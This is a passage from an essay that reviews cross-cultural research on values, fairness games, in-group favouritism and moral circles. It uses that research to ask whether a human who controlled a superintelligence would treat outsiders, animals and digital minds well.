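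Some of these widely shared preferences would be alarming in a ruler. Visitors from around the world thought, on average, that a homeless person's life should count for less than an executive's. In 2017, a German ethics commission had already proposed that driverless cars make no distinction between people based on personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues say that policymakers need not follow public opinion on these questions. A superintelligence guided by the average human preference might rank people in ways that many would reject on reflection.

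When Awad and colleagues grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by their preferences, three clusters emerged:

- **Western:** North America and much of Europe
- **Eastern:** places such as Japan and Taiwan, along with Islamic countries such as Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia
- **Southern:** broadly Central and South America, plus territories once under French leadership

The clusters differ mostly in how strong their preferences are. The Western cluster was the most likely to show a strong preference for saving the larger number. *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, a separate survey in Britain and Japan, found that Japanese respondents cared much more than British respondents about protecting pedestrians, a pattern also seen in the Eastern cluster. The researchers suggest that a sense of social responsibility may explain this, as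 may lower car ownership in Japan.

The same website offered three versions of the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless someone else dies. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports the choices of 70,000 people. Averaged across countries, 81 percent would divert the trolley onto a track where it would kill one worker, and 72 percent would still divert it if that worker's body were needed to stop the trolley. Only 51 percent would push a large man off a footbridge into its path.

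The order of the three cases was the same in all 42 countries, although people in Eastern countries were generally less willing to sacrifice anyone. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* (2025) mentions a similar study of 45 countries with broadly consistent results. It also argues that Awad and colleagues had no evidence for attributing the common order to basic mental processes rather than cultural norms.

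People can rank values in the same order and still disagree about what to do. Judging by these figures, if we know only that a controller is human, the odds are close to even that he would kill a man with his own hands to save five others. A controller of superintelligence could face such choices on a far larger scale.

Social pressure may explain part of the reluctance. Awad and colleagues found that people were less willing to sacrifice someone in countries where it is hard to make new friends. Other research has found that people who endorse such sacrifices seem less trustworthy, so endorsing them could be risky for anyone who cannot easily replace lost friends. A ruler who needed nobody's friendship would lose this restraint if the pressure only stops people from voicing the view, but might keep it if the pressure makes the act feel unthinkable.

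Both studies on the Moral Machine website relied on people who chose to visit it. In the trolley study, about a third of participants were young, college-educated men.

### How far to trust the answers

Survey respondents may give answers that make them look good. Schwartz and Bardi reply that in Finland and Israel, people more inclined to present themselves favourably did not rate values as more important. They also cite studies from around 20 countries in which value ratings were related as expected to behaviour such as voting, cooperation and delinquency. This evidence gives reasonable grounds for trusting anonymous surveys, but not for trusting the answers of someone who hoped to control a superintelligence, because that person would have a strong motive to appear benevolent.

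Translation doesn't seem to have affected the ranking much, since it came out much the same across the questionnaire's 39 languages despite different shades of meaning in each. Schwartz and Bardi also left 11 of the 56 values out of their scores, including "true friendship" and "meaning in life", because they meant different things in different places. When they split the remaining values at random into two halves, the two sets of scores usually agreed well (an average correlation of 0.82).

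The scales may not measure the same thing everywhere. Schwartz and Bardi admit that rating abstract words on a numerical scale does not suit some of the world's population. In six samples, from Fiji, Namibia, Nigeria, Thailand and Uganda, the answers did not separate several of the ten value types. Unreliable data may therefore partly explain some of the exceptions to the common ranking. Strack and Dobewall re-examined an earlier finding, based only on European data, that the circle of values fits "somewhat less well in less developed societies".

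Researchers have since tested a revised questionnaire with 19 narrower values. For almost all of them, the same items measured the value in every group, and did so about equally well. Comparing national averages requires a stricter condition, that people in different countries who care equally about a value also give it equal ratings.

People who share a value can also disagree about how it applies. Hanel and colleagues note that Turks value equality as much as other Europeans do but support equality between men and women less. In Turkey, people who valued equality more were slightly less likely to support gender equality, whereas in most other European countries they were more likely to.

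Hanel and colleagues asked students and others at universities in Brazil, India and Britain to describe situations in which a given value mattered. When asked about protecting the environment, 62 percent of the Brazilians mentioned putting rubbish in a bin, compared with 3 percent of the Indians. Brazilians also tended to understand "social power" as social responsibility. But examples varied so much within each country that few clear national differences emerged.

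In a second experiment, Brazilians and Britons read 137 examples and picked the value each one served. Both groups clearly chose the intended value for 86 of them, so most of the value words had a common meaning. One of the exceptions was "Living your own life and not following the crowd." 83 percent of the Britons chose freedom, while 84 percent of the Brazilians chose self-discipline, which belongs to a type of value that Schwartz places opposite freedom.

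Under a single ruler, such disagreements would matter most when they concern killing. Every culture forbids some homicide, as Awad and colleagues point out, but cultures disagree about what counts as self-defence or provocation, and about which crimes deserve death. A controller could sincerely rate human life as supremely important and still execute people for acts that are legal in a neighbouring country.

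## Do people in different cultures give up money to be fair?

People can rate equality as important in a survey without giving anything up, so economists and anthropologists have also watched what people do with real money. Their experiments mostly use three simple games between anonymous players. In each game, a purely selfish player has an obvious best choice, so choosing anything else suggests motives other than self-interest.

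### Three games and the selfish way to play them

In the ultimatum game, the first player gets, say, $100 and offers part of it to the second. If the first offers $30 and the second accepts, the first keeps $70 and the second gets $30. If the second refuses, both get nothing. A selfish second player would accept even $1, and a selfish first player who expected this would offer $1.

In the dictator game, the second player can no longer refuse, so a selfish first player gives nothing. If the first player gives away $20 of the $100, the first player keeps $80 and the second gets $20.

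The public goods game measures how much people contribute to a group. In one version, four players each get 20 tokens and decide how many to put into a shared project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each player, whoever contributed it. If all four put in everything, each ends up with 32 tokens (0.4 × 80), and if nobody contributes, each keeps 20. But if three contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing, the fourth ends up with 44 (20 plus 0.4 × 60) and the others with 24 each. A player gives up 1 token and gets back 0.4 for each one contributed, so a selfish player contributes nothing, whatever the others do.

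Nearly all the early players of the ultimatum game were university students, and they did not play selfishly. *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005) reports that students typically offer 40 to 45 percent and refuse offers of 20 percent about half the time. Raising the stakes to as much as three months' income barely changes the results. Students in Pittsburgh, Tokyo, Jerusalem and Ljubljana played similarly, so a sense of fairness looked like a fixed part of human nature.

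### Fifteen small-scale societies

In 1996, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich ran the ultimatum game with the Machiguenga, who farm and forage in the Peruvian Amazon. They offered 26 percent on average, while students in Los Angeles offered 48 percent under the same procedure. Twelve field researchers then ran the game in 15 societies of foragers, herders and small farmers to find out whether the Machiguenga were unusual. Players divided at least a day's wages.

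| Society | Average offer | Offers refused | Everyday life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamalera, Indonesia | 57% | 4 of 20 (sham offers) | Whaling crews divide each catch by strict rules |
| Aché, Paraguay | 48% | 0 of 51 | Hunters give their meat to the other households |
| Au, Papua New Guinea | 43% | 8 of 30 | Accepting a gift creates a debt |
| Tsimane, Bolivia | 37% | 0 of 70 | Little cooperation outside the family |
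| Hadza, Tanzania | 33% | 13 of 55 | People share meat for fear of gossip and ostracism |
| Machiguenga, Peru | 26% | 1 of 21 | Little cooperation outside the family |

First players did not commonly make the smallest possible offer in any society. Second players came closer to the selfish prediction, accepting nearly every offer in about half of the societies. The Tsimane did so even though almost half of the offers they received were 30 percent or less.

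The Au and their neighbours the Gnau often offered more than half, and other players refused these offers about as often as stingy ones. Henrich and colleagues explain that in Melanesia, someone who accepts a large gift owes the giver a favour, which the giver can call in at an awkward time, and has lower status until the debt is repaid. Because a gift can be a way to gain power over someone, some subjects of a ruler who gave everyone a comfortable income might feel that he had bought them, even if he thought he was being generous.

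The researchers ranked the societies on two measures: how much people gain by working with others outside the family, and a combination of market trade, settlement size and political complexity. They produced some of the rankings by standing in a line and swapping places until everyone agreed on the order. Offers were higher where either measure was higher, and together the two accounted for 47 percent of the variation in average offers between societies. We can't tell from the data whether trade makes people fairer or fairness makes trade easier.

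A person's society explained only about 12 percent of the variation in individual offers, much as country explained little of the variation in survey answers about values. Sex, age, schooling and relative wealth did not consistently predict offers either. So the games are no more help than the surveys in choosing a fair-minded controller by background.

Some players treated the game like a situation they already knew. The Orma, who herd cattle in Kenya, named the public goods game after the *harambee*, a village collection for a road or a school. Richer households are expected to give more to a harambee, and richer Orma gave more in that game, though not in the ultimatum game. If people borrow their rules from familiar situations, a controller's behavior would depend a lot on what they thought ruling with a superintelligence was like. Someone who saw it as running a charity might behave very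 differently from someone who saw it as owning a company, even if both had the same values.

### Markets, religion and the cost of punishing

The same researchers and some new colleagues then ran a second round of games, again in 15 populations, ten of them new (Henrich, Ensminger and colleagues, 2010, *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment*). They measured involvement in markets by the share of calories that households bought rather than grew, hunted or fished. The average share ranged from zero among the Hadza to 100 percent in Accra and Missouri. An increase from zero to 100 percent predicted a rise of about 17 percentage points in what people gave in the dictator game.

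Christians and Muslims also gave 6 to 10 points more than followers of local religions in the dictator and ultimatum games. The difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for continent, so they treat it as tentative.

Henrich and colleagues conclude that people in small communities without markets or world religions show relatively little concern for fairness towards strangers. All communities were probably like that until about 10,000 years ago. This weakens the hope that the inherited human design described by Tooby and Cosmides will guarantee fairness to all. People may have evolved the ability to learn a norm of fairness towards strangers but acquired the norm itself from particular institutions. An adult who had learned it would probably keep it, since Henrich and colleagues report that these preferences change little after early adulthood. But the heirs of a ruler who never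 had to trade with anyone might not learn it.

The second round also tested whether people would pay to punish unfairness. In *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies*, Henrich, McElreath and colleagues (2006) used a version of the dictator game with an onlooker. If the first player has $100 to divide, the onlooker gets $50 and can spend $10 of it to take $30 from the first player. A selfish onlooker would never do so, but two-thirds of onlookers paid to punish a player who had given nothing. The share ranged from about 28 percent among the Tsimane and Hadza to over 90 percent among the Gusii and Maragoli of Kenya.

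In every population, people punished offers more the less equal they were, but the amount of punishment differed greatly. In the ultimatum game, fewer than 15 percent of players in five societies would refuse an offer of a tenth of the money, but more than 60 percent would in four others. Larger communities punished more, perhaps because gossip works less well where people do not all know one another. People outside New Guinea also refused generous offers. In six of the 14 non-student populations, players grew more likely to refuse as offers rose above half.

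Other research has reached similar conclusions. *Third-party punishment is common across human societies but varies with socioecology*, by Garfield, Fiorio and colleagues, reports the finding in its title. A study of children aged 4 to 14 in six societies, described in ASU News' *A universal human psychological response* (2020), found similarities in how this kind of punishment develops and how social norms influence it. In remarks quoted by The Psychologist, the evolutionary psychologist John Tooby was more cautious about the anonymous games. Our ancestors lived in small groups where everybody knew everybody, he pointed out, so evolution had no chance to adapt people to punishing anonymously. Players may be following habits formed among people who would remember what they did.

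### Punishing the generous

Punishment helps a group only if it falls on the right people. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter had 1,120 students in 16 cities play the public goods game described above. Groups of four played ten rounds without punishment and ten with it. In the rounds with punishment, players saw what the others had contributed and could pay one token to deduct three from any of them. Nobody learned who had punished whom.

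Students in every city studied punished those who contributed less than they did. In some cities, they also punished people who contributed as much or more, which the researchers call antisocial punishment. It was rare in Boston, Melbourne and Nottingham and most common in Muscat, Athens and Riyadh. Some groups punished high contributors as harshly as low contributors.

| City | Average contribution without punishment (of 20 tokens) | With punishment |
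|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Students in Muscat cooperated more than students in Boston when punishment wasn't possible. When they could punish each other, the Boston students contributed almost everything, while contributions in Muscat stayed the same. Across the 16 cities, contributions were lower where there was more antisocial punishment (a correlation of −0.90), and in five cities the chance to punish made no significant difference to cooperation.

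The most likely motive is revenge. Players who had lost tokens in one round tended to punish cooperators more in the next, presumably because they suspected the cooperators of having punished them. But some may have enjoyed dominating others, or resented people who made them look stingy. Antisocial punishment was more common in countries where the rule of law was weak and where survey respondents were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare dodging. The players were university students, who do not represent their countries. They were also strangers to one another, which may matter more where people mostly cooperate within close circles.

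The desire to punish wrongdoers worked as a safeguard in Boston, but it could be dangerous in a ruler, who might punish a popular benefactor or an honest official for making him look bad. The students had to pay for each punishment and could take at most 30 tokens from any one player. A controller of superintelligence would give up almost nothing to punish someone and would have no such limit.

The countries that most admire selflessness do not necessarily cooperate best. In *The Power of Tolerance vs. Unselfishness as a Cultural Determinant of Cooperation*, Eriksson, Simpson and Vartanova (2021) compared the qualities that people want children to learn with behaviour in an online game, in which players could give money to a partner who would receive double the amount. Cooperation was higher in societies that emphasised tolerance and respect for other people, while an emphasis on unselfishness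 mattered less. They suggest that unselfish people are often kind only to their own group, whereas tolerance makes it easier to trust strangers and forgive small offences.

### Getting less and getting more

A person can object to an unequal division because he gets too little or because he gets too much. Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues (2015), in *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies*, tested for each objection separately in 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15. The two children sat facing each other across an apparatus loaded with treats, and one of them, the decider, pulled one of two handles. According to the Harvard Gazette, the green handle delivered the treats to both children, and the red one dropped them all into a bowl, so that neither child got any. In some rounds, each child stood to get one treat. In others, the decider stood to get one and the other child four, or the reverse.

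In all seven countries, children eventually gave up their own treat to stop another child from getting four. They did this by age 4 to 6 in the United States and Canada, and by 10 in a Maya village in Mexico. Only children in the United States, Canada and Uganda also gave up four treats because the other child would get just one, and they began to do this several years later. Blake and colleagues wonder whether the Ugandan children picked up the idea from Western teachers and researchers who often visited their schools.

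A controller of superintelligence would almost never be the one who got less, so only a dislike of getting *more* could restrain him. Children in four of the seven countries did not show that dislike, though they may still develop it as teenagers or adults, since the study did not follow them that far. Where children did show it, their motive may have been partly selfish, because a child who turns down an unfair advantage gains a reputation as a good partner. The dislike of getting less may have more to do with status than with fairness, and in a controller it might appear as anger at anyone who seemed to be catching up.

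### Lost wallets

Players in laboratory games know that researchers are studying them. In *Civic Honesty Around the Globe* (2019), Cohn and colleagues avoided this by handing in more than 17,000 "lost" wallets at banks, hotels, post offices and other public places in 40 countries. An assistant gave each wallet to an employee, said he had found it outside, and left. The wallets were transparent and held business cards with the owner's name and email address. Some also held about $13 in local currency.

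Employees contacted the owner about 40 percent of the time when the wallet held no money and 51 percent of the time when it did. In the United States, Britain and Poland, the researchers also tried wallets with about $94. The rate in those countries rose from 46 percent with no money to 61 percent with the smaller sum and 72 percent with the larger. Economists asked to predict the results had not expected these increases. Cohn and colleagues think that keeping more money makes people feel more like thieves. Employees were also more likely to report a wallet that contained a key, which was useful only to the owner, so concern for the owner seems to have influenced them too.

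Reporting rates varied far more between countries than between wallets with and without money. Averaged over both kinds of wallet, the rate ranged from about 14 percent in China to about 76 percent in Switzerland. Some of that gap may reflect how readily people use email, since an employee who kept the wallet safe and waited for its owner, without sending an email, would have counted as not reporting it.

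This is some of the best evidence for premise 3, the claim that a controller would act on shared values, because a larger temptation made people more honest. But it depends on people seeing the act as theft. The wallet had a named owner, and everyone knows they shouldn't keep other people's wallets. A ruler who believed he rightly owned the wealth his superintelligence created would not feel like a thief for keeping it.

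### When the other side cannot refuse

Pure selfishness was not the norm in any of the societies that played these games. *Evolution and the ultimatum game* notes that several meta-analyses, which pool many studies, also contradict the prediction that people will play selfishly. But a fair offer was about a quarter of the money in one place and more than half in another, and generous players might be thanked or fined.

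Most of these players also had to consider how someone else would react, so an ultimatum offer may show fear of refusal as well as kindness. Henrich and colleagues estimated which offer would have earned the first player the most, given what others in the same society refused. The Hadza and one group of Tanzanian farmers offered about that much. Most other groups offered more, but selfish players who were pessimistic about refusals could have offered the same amounts.

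The dictator game removes that fear because the other player cannot refuse, and three of the societies played it too. The Orma gave 31 percent, down from 44 percent in the ultimatum game. The Tsimane gave 32 percent, down from 37, and the Hadza gave 20 percent, down from 33. So most of the generosity remained. In the second round of studies, adding an onlooker who could punish usually lowered the average offer.

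If a controller gave away even a fifth of what a superintelligence could produce, as the average Hadza dictator did with a day's wages, everyone else might be very well off. But the argument for trusting any controller has to hold for the least generous person, not just the average one, and among university students the most common gift in the dictator game is nothing. The players were also usually dealing with someone from their own community rather than an out-group. In the standard game, the worst a dictator could do was keep the money. Researchers have since let dictators take the other player's money as well, which is closer to the position of a ruler whom nobody can stop.

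## How far do care and fairness extend to outsiders?

Every society can have the same moral rule and still apply it only to its own members. If two neighbouring villages each forbid killing "one of us", an anthropologist would record a rule against killing in both, but neither rule would protect a visitor from the other village.

Psychologists call it parochialism when people apply moral rules more strongly to their in-group (the people they count as their own) than to the out-group (everyone else). A ruler who is kind and fair only to his family and officers is an extreme case.

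### Wrongs that happen somewhere else

In *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, the anthropologist Daniel Fessler and his colleagues tested whether people's judgements of wrongdoing are parochial. They read seven stories to 237 adults in five small-scale societies, a Ukrainian village and urban California. In the stories, a man steals a stranger's money, beats his wife without provocation, injures a friend over an accident, cheats a stranger in a market, falsely calls a rival a thief, bribes a witness or rapes a woman he doesn't know. Participants rated each act on a five-point scale. They then rated it again, supposing that a local authority had called it "not bad", that it had happened long ago, or that it had happened far away in another society.

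In all seven places, people judged the acts less bad when they were long ago or far away. An authority's approval had the same effect in four places, and the results in the other three leaned the same way. People generally still thought the acts were bad. The Ukrainian villagers softened their judgements a lot, the Californians less, and the villagers of Yasawa, in Fiji, much less.

Fessler and colleagues think this pattern makes evolutionary sense. Condemning someone can start a quarrel, and its benefits, such as deterring cheats and earning a good reputation, come from people nearby. Their results count against an influential theory, pioneered by the psychologist Elliot Turiel, that adults see rules about harm and justice as binding everywhere, whatever the authorities say.

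Participants may have been guessing how people in the other time or place would judge the act. The researchers can't rule this out, but they point out that people tend to romanticise the past, so participants would probably have imagined their ancestors as stricter. A bigger limitation is that moving a crime to another society makes both the criminal and the victim outsiders, so we can't tell whether participants cared less about the victim or felt less need to condemn the criminal.

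The effect of authority is also worrying, because a controller of superintelligence would be the highest authority anywhere. If he said that a distant group deserved its treatment, his own people might object less.

### Favouring your own and wishing others harm

People also treat insiders better in games played for money, though the difference is modest. *In-group favoritism in cooperation* (Balliet, Wu and De Dreu, 2014) pooled 212 experiments and found that people cooperated more with insiders, by 0.32 standard deviations. If you picked one decision about an insider and one about an outsider at random, the insider would get the better treatment roughly 59 percent of the time.

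The gap was wider (0.42) in games where players' earnings depended on one another, and narrower (0.19) in games like the dictator game, where one player alone decides the outcome. Part of the favouritism may come from expecting insiders to return the favour, which a controller would not need. But researchers do not yet know how much comes from this expectation and how much from caring more about insiders, according to *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism*, a review of such games.

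In *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world*, Romano, Sutter and colleagues (2021) tested whether 18,411 people would favour their compatriots. Each player had 10 units of money and chose how many to give to a partner, who had the same choice. Gifts doubled in value, so two players who gave everything would end up with 20 each, while two who gave nothing would keep 10 each. But a player always earned most by giving nothing, whatever the partner did. Partners came from the player's own nation, another nation, or an unnamed one.

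Players gave significantly more to compatriots than to foreigners in 39 of the 42 nations. The average gap was small, at 0.22 standard deviations, and neither the rule of law nor religiosity predicted where it would be larger. The gap varied far more between individuals in the same country than between countries. Players gave more when they believed their choices would appear online under a pseudonym, but they favoured compatriots just as much when their choices were private. So a controller whom nobody could observe would probably still favour compatriots.

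Someone who favours compatriots need not wish foreigners any harm. Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues (2025), in *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict*, separate the two motives with a simple formula for what a person wants:

u = x + α·xᵢ + γ·xₒ

Here x is the person's own payoff, xᵢ is an in-group member's and xₒ is an out-group member's. α is how much the person cares about the in-group member, and γ is how much they care about the out-group member. Someone with an α of 0.5 and a γ of 0.2 favours insiders but still wants outsiders to do well. If γ is zero, the person neglects outsiders, and if it is negative, the person hates them and would give up some of their own payoff to make them worse off.

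Neglect and mild favouritism seem to be much more common than hate. In five studies with 1,121 people, Böhm and colleagues had participants divide money between themselves and an insider, and then between an insider and an outsider. In 51 percent of the measurements, people treated the two groups about equally, and in 43 percent they mildly favoured their own. Only about 6 percent fell into any other category, including wanting the out-group to lose. The participants included 111 Nyangatom, members of a small-scale society in Ethiopia whose conflicts with neighbouring peoples are often deadly. Of these, 100 showed only mild favouritism even when the outsider belonged to a hostile group.

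Balliet and colleagues also found that people were favouring insiders rather than acting against outsiders, and so did Romano and colleagues. One exception is *Ingroup Favoritism and Outgroup Non-Cooperation in a Stag Hunt Coordination Game*, where people cooperated less with outsiders than with strangers they knew nothing about. Romano and colleagues warn that their own game is a poor test of hostility, because the worst a player could do was give nothing.

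Care for insiders can lead people to harm outsiders. Böhm and colleagues asked 193 fans of two rival German football clubs to keep some money or put it into a pool that paid their fellow fans and cost the rival fans. Among people who favoured their own club equally, the more generous ones put in more, and so cost the rival fans more. In a similar game between American Democrats and Republicans, players could also help their own side without hurting the other, and generous players mostly did that. A ruler's kindness to his own people is therefore safest for outsiders when the two groups are not competing for the same thing.

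### Dividing money between other people

A controller with more wealth than he could ever use would mostly be choosing between other people. In *Universalism*, Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2025) gave about 64,000 people in 60 countries a choice of that kind. Interviewers asked them to imagine having to give away $1,000, adjusted for local incomes. They divided it between a stranger from their own country and someone closer, such as a relative, a friend, a neighbour, or a person of the same religion or ethnic background. In a final question, they divided it between a random compatriot and someone from anywhere in the world. The two recipients always had the same standard of living.

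On average, people gave about 37 percent of the money to the more distant person. Just over a quarter split it equally, 60 percent gave more to the closer person but not everything, 6 percent gave the closer person everything, and the rest slightly favoured the more distant person. If each extra dollar matters less to someone who already has more, we can use these splits to estimate how much people care about each recipient. On the curve the researchers use for this, someone who gives 37 percent to the more distant person cares about them roughly 0.6 times as much as about the closer person (37 divided by 63).

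Half of the respondents heard a version that asked what would be *morally right*, but this changed the insider's share by only 0.6 percentage points. Many people evidently think it is right to favor their own group, so we can't assume that a controller who reflected on morality would start treating everyone equally.

Country averages ranged from about 26 percent in China, India and Israel to 46 percent in Ethiopia, but country explained only 8.4 percent of the variation between individuals. Women gave the distant person about 2 points more than men did, and people below their country's median age gave about 2 points more than older people. Richer and more religious people gave slightly less. College graduates were more even-handed in rich Western countries but less so in poorer ones. In countries with higher scores, people's trust in strangers and foreigners was closer to their trust in family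 and neighbours.

An even split of the money is a sign of impartiality, but the score doesn't measure how much people care about anyone at all. Someone who cared about nobody could easily divide it equally and look like a perfect universalist.

### Did war make people both kind and hostile?

One explanation for parochialism would make it hard to separate from kindness. Choi and Bowles (2007), in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, simulated 20 groups of early humans with two inherited traits, altruism towards the group and hostility to outsiders. The traits combine into four types of people:

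| | Hostile to outsiders | Tolerant of outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| **Altruist** | Contributes to the group and fights for it | Contributes to the group and gains from peaceful contact |
| **Non-altruist** | Contributes nothing and avoids fighting | Contributes nothing and gains from peaceful contact |

Neither altruism nor hostility to outsiders benefits the individual. An altruist gives up 0.01 units to produce 0.02 for the group, but the group's 26 members share this equally, so the altruist gets back less than 0.001. Hostile people forgo the gains from dealing with other groups. Within any one group, tolerant people who contribute nothing therefore leave the most children.

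War changes the result. Two groups that meet are more likely to clash if either has many hostile members, and the group with more hostile altruists tends to win. Its children then take over the losers' land. Groups with many fighters therefore spread, even though each fighter would do better by staying out of the fighting.

Over thousands of generations, the simulated population spent most of its time in one of two states. In the warlike state, two-thirds of people were hostile altruists and three-quarters of meetings between groups were hostile. In the peaceful state, 4 percent were hostile altruists and about a quarter of meetings were hostile. The population could switch from peace to war in fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years.

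If human kindness evolved this way, evidence of kindness within groups would give outsiders no reason to expect the same treatment. But Choi and Bowles say that there is no evidence that the genes in their model exist, and that teaching and experience can redirect or even override parochialism. According to Böhm and colleagues, heavy criticism of the genetic version's assumptions has led most scholars to find it implausible. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* mentions shared child-rearing and the need to find food together as rival explanations for human cooperation.

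The model might still describe how culture changes people's preferences within a few generations. Böhm and colleagues tested that version and got mixed results. Nyangatom who lived near hostile neighbours were more generous to their own people than Nyangatom who lived further away, but no more parochial. Americans were slightly more parochial about pairs of groups that they saw as in fierce conflict. The original model can't account for the American result, because it treats a person as equally hostile to every out-group.

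Generosity to insiders and bias against outsiders don't seem to go together. In the German and American samples, people who were more generous to insiders also tended to treat outsiders more equally (correlations of roughly 0.4 to 0.6). Among the Nyangatom, there was no relationship. So, at least in places like Germany and the United States, choosing a controller who is kind to insiders would not mean choosing one who is hostile to outsiders.

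### Can the circle widen?

Trade may extend concern to outsiders. Henrich and colleagues found that people in communities more dependent on markets gave more in the dictator game, but the recipients weren't clearly outsiders. Cappelen and colleagues provide indirect support, finding that people favour their own more in countries where production traditionally depended on extended families, or on irrigation systems that neighbours had to maintain together. These correlations don't show what caused what, and people in richer countries, if anything, favoured their own slightly more.

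Democracy may also help. Cappelen and colleagues found that, among people of the same age or living in the same country, those who had lived longer under democracy tended to treat strangers more equally. But the effect is statistically significant only after the researchers reversed the answers of about 7 percent of respondents, who seemed to have mixed up the two recipients. If the effect is real, a permanent ruler's heirs, growing up without democracy, might become more parochial than he was.

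People who identify with humanity as a whole treat foreigners better. In *Behavioral evidence for global consciousness transcending national parochialism*, Liu, Choi and colleagues (2023) sorted about 11,000 people in the United States and five Asian societies by how strongly they identified with all humanity and how open they were to other cultures. In a game like the one in the 42-nation study, high scorers gave foreigners 56 percent of their money, while low scorers gave 45 percent. High scorers favoured compatriots by 3 points and low scorers by 6. These differences are small, and the researchers measured an outlook people already had. They did not show that anyone can instil it in an adult, let alone a ruler.

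Religion could extend fairness to outsiders by persuading people that a god is watching how they treat strangers. Purzycki, Apicella and colleagues (2016), in *Cross-cultural dataset for the evolution of religion and morality project*, tested this with 591 people at eight sites, including Hadza camps in Tanzania and a city in Siberia. Each player sat alone with 30 coins, two cups and a two-coloured die. Before each roll, the player silently chose a cup. One colour meant the coin went into that cup, and the other meant it went into the opposite cup. Players could easily cheat because nobody else knew which cup they had chosen, but honest players would average 15 coins in each cup.

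In both games, one cup belonged to a distant stranger of the same religion. The other belonged to the player in the first game and to a local believer in the second. People played more fairly towards the distant stranger if they thought their god knew about mistreatment of others and punished it.

Later results are weaker. Bendixen, Lightner and colleagues (2023), in *Gods are watching and so what?*, describe a follow-up at 15 sites that found a small but robust link between fair play and belief in gods who watch and punish. To test whether it mattered that the god cared about morality, they had participants list what angered their god. The share of moral offences on these lists did not reliably predict how participants played. Other researchers had found that reminders of supernatural punishment made the Ik of Uganda more generous to a needy neighbour, but another study found no clear link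 between such beliefs and charitable giving.

Even the positive results concern strangers of the same faith, so they don't show that fairness extends to people outside it. The fairness also seems to come from the fear of being caught by a god, so a controller who didn't believe in such a god would have nobody to fear.

### Who would be a controller's outsiders?

Any controller would be a stranger to nearly everyone alive. He might count a family, a company, a nation or the followers of a creed as his own, and animals and digital minds would probably be even further outside his group. Those who had resisted his rise would be most at risk because they would be in open conflict with him, and the American results suggest that people become more parochial when they see a conflict as intense.

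Herd's argument that slight goodwill would be enough depends on help taking very little effort. Suppose one unit of the controller's effort makes a stranger 1,000 units better off. If γ, the weight he gives the stranger's welfare, is just 0.01, he values that gain at 10 units and will help. If γ is zero, he has no reason to help. If it is −0.01, he would spend one unit of effort to make the stranger 1,000 units worse off. When both help and harm take almost no effort, whether he wishes outsiders well at all matters more than how much he cares about them.

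Most people in the surveys and games gave outsiders something, which favours Herd. Even the 6 percent who gave the closer person everything may not have been indifferent to the stranger, because they had to choose between the two, whereas a controller with vast wealth could provide for both.

But some things stay scarce however rich the world becomes, such as particular pieces of land, high status and political control. A controller could give outsiders food and medicine and lose almost nothing, but he could lose his position if he gave them a say in how he ruled. If his followers wanted a valley where outsiders lived, his care for his followers would be a reason to take it, as it was for the generous football fans. If he didn't care about the people in the valley, he would have no reason of his own to stop, and he could destroy their homes without hating them, much as an unaligned AI might.

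## Would human values protect animals and digital minds?

The people in that valley would be human, but a controller would also rule over animals and perhaps digital minds. Whether shared values protected them would depend on the controller's moral circle, the set of beings whose interests a person thinks matter morally.

Under a superintelligence, most of the beings able to suffer might be ones that people care about little or not at all. People slaughter roughly 80 billion land animals for food each year, about ten for every human. Digital minds could one day outnumber those animals because software is easy to copy. The superintelligence itself might be a digital mind.

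### Chickens and rose bushes

*Moral expansiveness* (Crimston, Bain and colleagues, 2016) measured the size of people's moral circles by asking participants to place 30 beings and things in one of four zones. The inner circle (3 points) is for those whose welfare the participant feels obliged to ensure. The outer circle (2) is for moderate concern, and the fringes (1) for minimal concern with no obligation. Everything else goes outside the boundary (0), where concern would be "extreme or nonsensical". In the first study, 117 Americans scored an average of 44 out of 90.

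| Group | Examples | Average score (0 to 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Family and friends | Partner, close friend | 2.97 |
| In-group | Fellow citizen, co-worker | 2.13 |
| Revered people | Soldier, charity worker | 1.80 |
| Stigmatised people | Refugee, gay person | 1.78 |
| Out-group | Foreigner, member of a rival party | 1.51 |
| "High-sentience" animals | Chimpanzee, dolphin, cow | 1.28 |
| Environment | Coral reef, old-growth forest | 1.18 |
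| "Low-sentience" animals | Chicken, fish, bee | 0.88 |
| Plants | Redwood, apple tree, rose bush | 0.84 |
| Villains | Murderer, terrorist | 0.37 |

Chickens, fish and bees scored about the same as trees and rose bushes. Most farmed land animals are chickens, so the average score for the animals people use most falls in the range where nobody owes them anything. But answers about animals varied widely. For chickens, fish and bees, the standard deviation was nearly as large as the average, so a controller picked at random might care about them a good deal or not at all.

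The scores are somewhat related to how people act. In a later study, Crimston and colleagues invited participants to join a letter-writing campaign for the Nonhuman Rights Project, which seeks legal rights for animals. The odds of joining rose by about 6 percent with each extra point on the scale, though the result was only just statistically significant.

Kirkland, Crimston and colleagues (2023), in *Moral expansiveness around the world*, gave the same scale to 6,665 people at 41 universities. Country explained only about 4 percent of the variation in total scores, much as it explained little of the variation in values and generosity. Within countries, people who trusted others more had larger moral circles. Students in richer or more democratic countries did not have significantly larger circles, which counts against the idea that prosperity alone widens them. But the analysis covers only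 total scores, so concern for animals may still differ between countries.

### Saving the person or the monkey

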